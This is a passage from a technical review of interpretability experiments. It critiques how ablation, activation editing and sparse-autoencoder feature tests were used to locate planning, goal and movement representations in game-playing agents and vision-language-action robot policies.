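For the opposite test, Taufeeque and colleagues took 10,000 situations from play and changed the channels' activations to call for a different move. They then counted how often they could make the agent take one:

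| Channels changed | Success |
|---|---|
| Next action (two groups of four) | 98.9% and 99.7% |
| Box movement | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 53.2% |
| Box and agent movement together | 88.1% |

Their explanation for the low score of the agent-movement channels is that these channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was. This is easy to check by separately scoring the moments when the agent isn't pushing a box. If the explanation is right, the score should rise well above 53.2%.

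All of these scores are generous, because an attempt counts as a success if the agent takes *any* of the alternative moves. If there are three alternatives and each works 48% of the time, independently of the others, the score is already 86%. In the earlier study, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the plan using a linear probe, a simple model that reads the plan from the activations. They succeeded in 82.5% of cases when any alternative direction counted, but in only 49.3% on average across directions. So the 86.3% score for box movement doesn't mean that the agent would follow 86.3% of the instructions someone wrote into it.

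A good control for this test would be to write equally large values into channels with no label. If these edits also changed the agent's move, but rarely to the intended one, the label would help identify which channels produce that move, whereas it would add nothing if they produced the intended move as often as edits to the labeled channels did.

Taufeeque and colleagues also used their account to fix a failure. On boards much larger than those in training, the plan's activation faded with distance, which suggested that stronger recurrent weights would carry it further. The original network solved zig-zag levels only up to 15 by 15 squares. When they multiplied the weights that update its memory by 1.2, it solved them up to 25 by 25. Multiplying all the network's weights worked less well, which is consistent with their account, but multiplying only the path channels' weights also worked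 less well. The plan may therefore depend on some channels outside the 59.

All these interventions were on one trained network. In four others, Taufeeque and colleagues found between 28 and 36 channels per network whose activity predicted future box or agent movements almost perfectly, compared with 38 in the original. The weights connecting these channels also followed similar patterns. But they report no ablations or rewritten plans for these four networks, so the evidence that the agent depends on such channels comes from a single training run.

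### Cheese that isn't there

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, applied both kinds of test to a network that controls a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner. In 11 of the 128 channels in a layer about halfway through the network, the positive activations seemed to follow the cheese's location.

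The claim was that these 11 channels affect the mouse's decisions mainly by indicating where the cheese is. Mini and colleagues tested this by replacing the channels' activations with those from a different maze. If so, the replacement should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, but should often change the mouse's choice when it isn't. They tried this in 200 mazes, at the square where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. The most probable action changed in 11% of cases when the cheese's location matched and in 40% when it didn't.

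They also did this with 11 channels chosen at random from the rest of the layer, and measured the average change in action probabilities over all the squares of 30 mazes:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's location mattered only for the labelled channels, as predicted. But even with the cheese in the same place, replacing those channels had a larger effect than replacing the random ones, so they must carry other information that the mouse uses. Mini and colleagues suspect they happened to select channels with unusually large effects. Choosing control channels that match the labelled ones in overall influence, not just in number, would correct for this. The averages look small partly because the mouse has no real choice of direction at most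 squares in a maze.

Mini and colleagues tried to redirect the mouse by setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in cheese channel 55, to +5.5. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze. They scored each target square by the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct path to it. For mazes of 13 by 13 squares with no cheese, the average score was 0.647 when they changed channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they changed all 11 channels. On a ten-step path, raising the score from 0.647 to 0.695 about doubles the chance of walking it without a wrong move, from 1.3% to 2.6%.

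Moving the real cheese to the target worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of locating cheese. Like the invisible buzzsaws in CoinRun, this comparison measures how much of the behaviour the known channels account for. It also fits the team's finding that zeroing channel 55 alone only slightly weakened the mouse's attraction to the cheese, a result that would have made the channel seem unimportant if ablation had been the only test.

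Adding activation can also fail when the label is correct. Mini and colleagues recorded the layer's activations with and without the cheese and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting it made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. One possible reason is that the cheese was already in view, so a stronger signal at the same place gave the network no new information. If so, the fifth step of the test works only where the feature is absent. Adding another vector, meant to represent the top-right corner, drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the mouse away.

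### An ablation that should help

Most labels imply that ablation will harm performance, which is easy to do. A prediction that ablation will *improve* performance is more likely to fail, so it is more convincing when it succeeds. *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* contains an example from the same mouse, involving channel 121 in the last convolutional layer.

When this channel's total activation was high, the way to the cheese was almost certainly up in mazes like those in training. In other mazes, the cheese was usually in a different direction, but the mouse still went up about 95% of the time. The right label is therefore "go up", not "the cheese is up". Going up is rarely useful when the cheese is in the bottom-right corner, so zeroing the channel should help the mouse reach it there.

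Zeroing channel 121 raised the mouse's success rate over 1,000 mazes from 40% to 52%, as predicted. The mouse solved 157 mazes it had failed before and failed 35 it had solved before, a split that chance can't plausibly explain. Checking two more predictions would make the test stronger. Zeroing channel 121 should lower the success rate when the cheese is up, and zeroing a "go down" channel should lower it when the cheese is in the bottom-right corner.

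Setting channel 121 to zero is reasonable because it is often close to zero. But channel 7 in the same layer ranges from about 20 to 55, so zeroing it would give the next layer a value it doesn't normally receive.

### When several targets share the same channels

All these tests assume that a channel, or a group of channels, has one function. That assumption fails for an agent that plays Heist, another maze game. The agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks on the way to a gem. Researchers ran it through the same maze four times with the same moves, changing only which of the four objects lay at the end. In the later convolutional layers, the same channels were active each time and their activity rose and fell together, with average correlations of 0.93 and 0.96 in two of the layers, but at a different level for each object.

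A picture or a set of patches might still suggest the label "blue key" for one of these channels. But ablating that channel would also disturb the search for the other objects, so the prediction that only blue-key failures will rise would be wrong.

Inserting artificial activation could be even more misleading. When the researchers changed the value at one position in a channel, the agent could go to a different object. Someone who tried only one value might have called it a green-key channel. Most of the values that worked were also beyond the 99.9th percentile of the channel's normal activity. Even a change with no information about any object could redirect the agent. In a maze with one object in each of four arms, the agent normally went to the blue key in 93% of trials. After the researchers added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, it went to the green key in 94%.

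The researchers could make more sense of the pattern after following the activations over whole episodes. Strongly negative values marked the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit, and they returned to nearly zero once it collected the object there. For this agent, zero therefore means that there is nothing left to collect, so it is not a neutral replacement. When the researchers set the activations in three of the four arms to zero, the agent always went to the remaining one. Zeroing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to keep it out of an arm, and leaving a single channel out of this set lowered the success rate by up to 25%. The agent avoided the zeroed arms even after the researchers shuffled the objects, so these channels indicate where to go rather than which object to look for.

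## Ablation in transformer-based robot policies

In CoinRun or Sokoban, an experimenter can inspect and test every channel in a layer. This is no longer practical with vision-language-action models, the large policies that take camera images and a written instruction. These models cut each image into patches and turn every patch into a list of numbers called a token. The words of the instruction become tokens too. A convolutional layer replaces its input with new channels, but a transformer layer adds to a running list h, the residual stream, which the model keeps for each token:

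next h = h + A + F

A comes from attention, which moves information between tokens, and F from a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Some models compute their actions in the same stack of layers, while others have a separate module, often called an action expert. The policy π0.5, for example, has a vision-language backbone and an 18-layer action expert, which takes ten steps to refine random noise into the next 50 actions.

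### Neurons, layers and learned features

The smallest unit in common use is a feed-forward neuron. The block's output is a weighted sum

F = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …

where each neuron has a fixed vector v and an activation m that depends on the input. Setting m to zero removes that neuron's contribution. The 7-billion-parameter policy OpenVLA has about 352,000 such neurons, so testing each on 125 episodes would take 44 million rollouts.

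A whole layer is the largest unit, and a model has only a few dozen of them. Between the two are features learned by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that experimenters train on recorded values of h from one layer. Its encoder turns h into a list z, usually longer than h, in which only about 64 entries are not zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild h from them:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Each entry of z is a feature, and d is the direction in which the feature pushes h. Each feature is meant to respond to one thing, unlike a single neuron, which often responds to several unrelated things.

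### Zeroing a whole layer

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, ran more than 420,000 rollouts on five vision-language-action models and one smaller policy without language. (This is a different Grant from the one who studied hidden pathways.) In one experiment they zeroed a layer at a time and measured success on the four LIBERO suites. The SmolVLA figures are averages over the layers of its action expert:

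| Suite | X-VLA intact | X-VLA, any layer zeroed | SmolVLA intact | SmolVLA, one layer zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 98.8% | 0% | 74.8% | 71.0% |
| Object | 98.8% | 0% | 87.6% | 76.5% |
| Spatial | 95.6% | 0% | 65.6% | 61.8% |
| Long | 87.6% | 0% | 41.2% | 19.2% |

The X-VLA and SmolVLA columns come from different interventions, which may explain why X-VLA seems to need every layer while SmolVLA seems to have layers to spare. In X-VLA, Grant and colleagues zeroed the layer's entire output, so the next layer received h = 0. SmolVLA's code bypasses the point where they could do this, so they zeroed only F, and the next layer received h + A.

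Setting h to zero erases what this layer added and everything earlier layers had written, including image information. A layer that added nothing would still get the maximum importance score. The uniform collapse therefore shows that information has to pass through the residual stream, which was already clear from the architecture. It doesn't show which layers perform which functions. Grant and colleagues call these results upper bounds on layer importance.

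OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous actions, also fell to 0% at each of the five layers zeroed this way. Yet in *Drop-Then-Recovery* (2026), the same model succeeded in 98.3% of episodes without half of its language layers, compared with 95.0% for the full model. Deleting a layer lets h pass through unchanged. The method also includes a recovery stage, as its title indicates, so it tests what a network can learn to do without. Still, a model can evidently score 0% for every layer zeroed and yet, after recovery, work without half its language layers.

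A more informative test would subtract only A + F and leave h in place. The results should also be reported layer by layer. SmolVLA averaged 19.2% on the long tasks, but its results ranged from 0% to 33% across layers, so at least one layer was essential there.

### Finding where a function lies

Grant and colleagues also replaced h instead of zeroing it. They recorded the last two layers of π0.5's action expert during one task and wrote the recording into the same layers during another. The arm's movements matched the recorded task more closely than the current one in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, compared with about half when they used a random direction of the same size. In a test with a real arm, they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recording, and the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials.

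They conclude that the expert holds a movement plan tied to fixed coordinates. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because overwriting the last layer's output leaves almost nothing for the policy to compute. They report that if the starting noise is also the same, the policy outputs exactly the recorded action. An arm that replays recorded actions will go to the recorded position regardless of how the policy represents that position.

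Their edits to the backbone are better evidence because they leave most of the computation intact. When they replaced π0.5's instruction with meaningless filler, it completed the intended task in 12 of 150 episodes. They then took the average difference between h with the true instruction and h with the filler. Adding this single direction to h at the instruction's tokens in an early backbone layer raised the number of successes to 113, while adding a random direction of the same size gave 6. So information about the goal passes through that layer, and the action expert uses it.

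### Clamping neurons for speed and height

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) labelled individual feed-forward neurons by the words each neuron's vector v would favour if that vector were the model's output. Some vectors favoured variants of "slow", others variants of "up". They then fixed the activations of a small group of neurons with similar labels at a constant, often 10. This would be zero ablation if the constant were zero, but a large constant adds activity.

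In simulation, OpenVLA's gripper moved 27.73% further on average with "fast" neurons clamped than with "slow" ones clamped. On a real arm controlled by the policy π0-FAST, clamping "low" neurons produced the lowest paths and clamping "slow" neurons produced the smallest movements. Clamping "high" neurons, "fast" neurons or six random neurons gave results much like no intervention. The speed test on the real arm was open-loop, because the robot carried out only the unclamped policy's actions while the clamped versions computed theirs alongside.

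Clamping can also make the policy fail at its task. Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that strong fixed clamping cut OpenVLA's success rate from 71.37% to as little as 1.8%. They argue that the clamped neurons can't directly control speed, because the policy sees one moment at a time and speed depends on several. This seems too strong, because a policy that can't measure its speed from one image can still choose how far to move next, and larger steps make the arm move faster. Their point does count against interpreting a "fast" neuron as a measure of the arm's current speed.

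Häon and colleagues showed that these neurons can slow the arm. They didn't test the policy with the neurons set to zero, so their results don't show that the policy normally uses these neurons to set its speed.

### When the autoencoder breaks the policy

A straightforward way to ablate a learned feature is to encode h, set the feature to zero and pass the decoder's output to the next layer. This output only approximates h, even when no feature is removed, and the approximation error alone can make the policy fail.

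Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, inserted autoencoders into four layers of OpenVLA, one at a time, without ablating anything. Success fell from 68.0% to 0.0%, 0.0%, 0.2% and 34.8%, in order from the earliest layer to the last, even though the reconstructions captured between 91% and 99.9% of the variance in h. Grant and colleagues likewise got 0% success at every layer but the last.

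A reconstruction can capture most of the variance in h and still make the policy fail if the policy relies on a small signal. If h had two independent parts with standard deviations of 10 and 0.3, a reconstruction that lost the smaller part would still capture 99.9% of the variance. OpenVLA is also unusually sensitive because it picks one of 256 bins for each of the seven numbers in an action, and a small error can change the bin. The failed policy typically output almost no movement, so the camera image stayed the same and the arm remained stuck.

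The remedy is to write back only the change. To ablate feature i, one passes on

h − zᵢdᵢ

which leaves the part of h that the autoencoder missed in place. With no feature ablated, h is untouched, so the intact policy is the right baseline. Both teams ablated features this way. If an experimenter passes on the full reconstruction instead, the baseline has to be the policy with the autoencoder inserted and every feature working. For X-VLA, whose success rate fell from 95.2% to 50.6% with insertion alone, comparing with the intact policy would make a useless feature look as if it were worth 45 points.

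The insertion test is worth running even with the better method. If the policy fails on the reconstruction, it depends on something the features don't capture, and a sweep over the features won't find it.

### Fifteen thousand feature ablations

Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 autoencoders and searched them for features that matched 79 concepts, such as "open" or "bowl". They scored each feature by

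(mean activation with the concept − mean without it) / standard deviation × share of samples in which the feature is active

They then ablated single features and measured the change in success for 15,096 pairs of a concept and a task:

| Policy | Intact | Autoencoder inserted | Ablations with no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 92% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 82% |
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 54% |
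| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 59% |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 28% |

Many of the other ablations caused large losses in π0.5's action expert and GR00T's action module. In most layers of these two modules, at least 40% of the pairs lost 50 points or more. In the other three models, this share was below 10% in almost every layer.

Grant and colleagues take the high no-effect rates as a sign that several features share each concept. They may be right, but the last column roughly follows the intact success rate, and chance alone could produce some of that pattern. Suppose each score came from ten independent episodes and "no effect" meant exactly the same number of successes. A harmless ablation would then show no effect 48% of the time at a success rate of 95.4%, but only 19% of the time at 67.3%. SmolVLA's low figure is therefore weak evidence that its features matter more. Its average change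 under ablation was between −4.7 and +0.8 points on three suites, and it showed a clear loss (17.7 points) only on the Spatial suite.

The effect of ablation also depends on how the features are chosen. On the Object suite, ablating features associated with a concept in π0.5 left success at 93%, whereas ablating features chosen because they tracked the arm's movements lowered it by 14 percentage points. Some concepts may seem redundant only because the scoring method selected features that the policy doesn't use.

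### Features tied to events

Jin and colleagues chose features by what the robot was doing. They found the moments in each rollout when the gripper's path changed, grouped similar moments into events such as a grasp or a release, and looked for features whose activity spiked or switched at those events. For comparison, they also took the features with the highest average activity and a random set of live features. They ablated a few of each kind, one at a time:

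| Part of the policy | Tied to events | Most active during the task | Random live features |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | −19.2 | −4.5 | +0.7 |
| π0.5 backbone, four layers | −0.7 to −2.7 | −0.2 to −2.8 | −0.3 to −1.0 |
| π0.5 action expert, four layers | −81.2 to −96.4 | −96.2 to −96.4 | −0.7 to −23.4 |

The entries are changes in success rate, in percentage points. In OpenVLA, ablating the event features reduced success much more than ablating the most active features, so high activity doesn't explain the effect.

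Removing nearly any strongly active feature from π0.5's action expert made the policy fail, probably in part because removing an active feature changes h more than removing a less active one. To check this, Jin and colleagues reduced the chosen feature in the expert's last layer by 40% instead of removing it, and compared the result with changing h by the same amount in other directions. Success fell from 99.0% to 77.0% for the feature, 79.5% for a direction from principal component analysis (a standard way to find the directions in which data vary most) and 89.0% for a random direction. The difference between the feature and the principal component direction is too small to be convincing.

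The event features also failed a test of specificity: ablating features specific to one task should hurt that task more than others. In OpenVLA, ablating features chosen from one task lowered success on that task by 17.8 points and on a different task by 17.3. In π0.5, the drops were 24.0 and 26.9 points. Unlike the buzzsaw edit in CoinRun, these ablations seem to damage skills that many tasks share, such as reaching and grasping.

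Success rates also did not reflect the full effect of ablation. Among OpenVLA rollouts that succeeded both with and without the edit, ablating an event feature moved the gripper's path by 4.47 centimetres on average, compared with 1.84 for a random feature.

### What carries over from channels

As with channels, zeroing a feature may remove only a constant offset. The features with the highest average activity may be on nearly all the time, so the collapse of π0.5's action expert may partly reflect the loss of a constant. Mean ablation would test this. Unlike ReLU outputs, feed-forward neurons in OpenVLA and π0.5 can take negative values, so zero isn't the bottom of their range.

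Single ablations can miss redundancy here too. Removing any single feature from π0.5's backbone had little effect, but removing 16 random live features together from its first layer lowered success on the Goal suite from 97.8% to 8.0%. The same removal at layer 16 made almost no difference. Layer 16 may still matter, because the action expert reads from every backbone layer and a late edit reaches only the few layers after it. Layers at different depths therefore need separate controls.

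Timing deserves more attention in channel sweeps. Ablating GR00T's features only early in an episode gave a success rate of 70.3%, almost the same as ablating them throughout (69.5%). Ablating them only in the middle or at the end gave about 86%. Jin and colleagues also found that 30 steps of suppression did more damage earlier in the rollout than just before the end.

Learned features, unlike channels, depend on a second training run. When Jin and colleagues retrained an autoencoder on the same policy from different random starts, any two versions shared at most two of their top five features. The overall effect of ablation was more stable. Across three autoencoders for π0.5's action expert, with new starting positions, ablating the top features lowered success by 67.0 to 88.7 points. A claim about a particular feature should therefore be checked in several autoencoders as well as several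 trained policies.

*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) chooses the property first, so that it can compare each edit's effect with a known quantity. This is one way to avoid relying on whichever features an autoencoder happens to find.

When a policy generates actions from random noise, the intact and ablated runs must use the same noise as well as the same starting positions. Experimenters can also change which object the instruction requests without changing the scene, a control that game-playing agents don't offer. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) combines such changes with activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, to find where the action modules of π0.5 and a newer GR00T process instructions.
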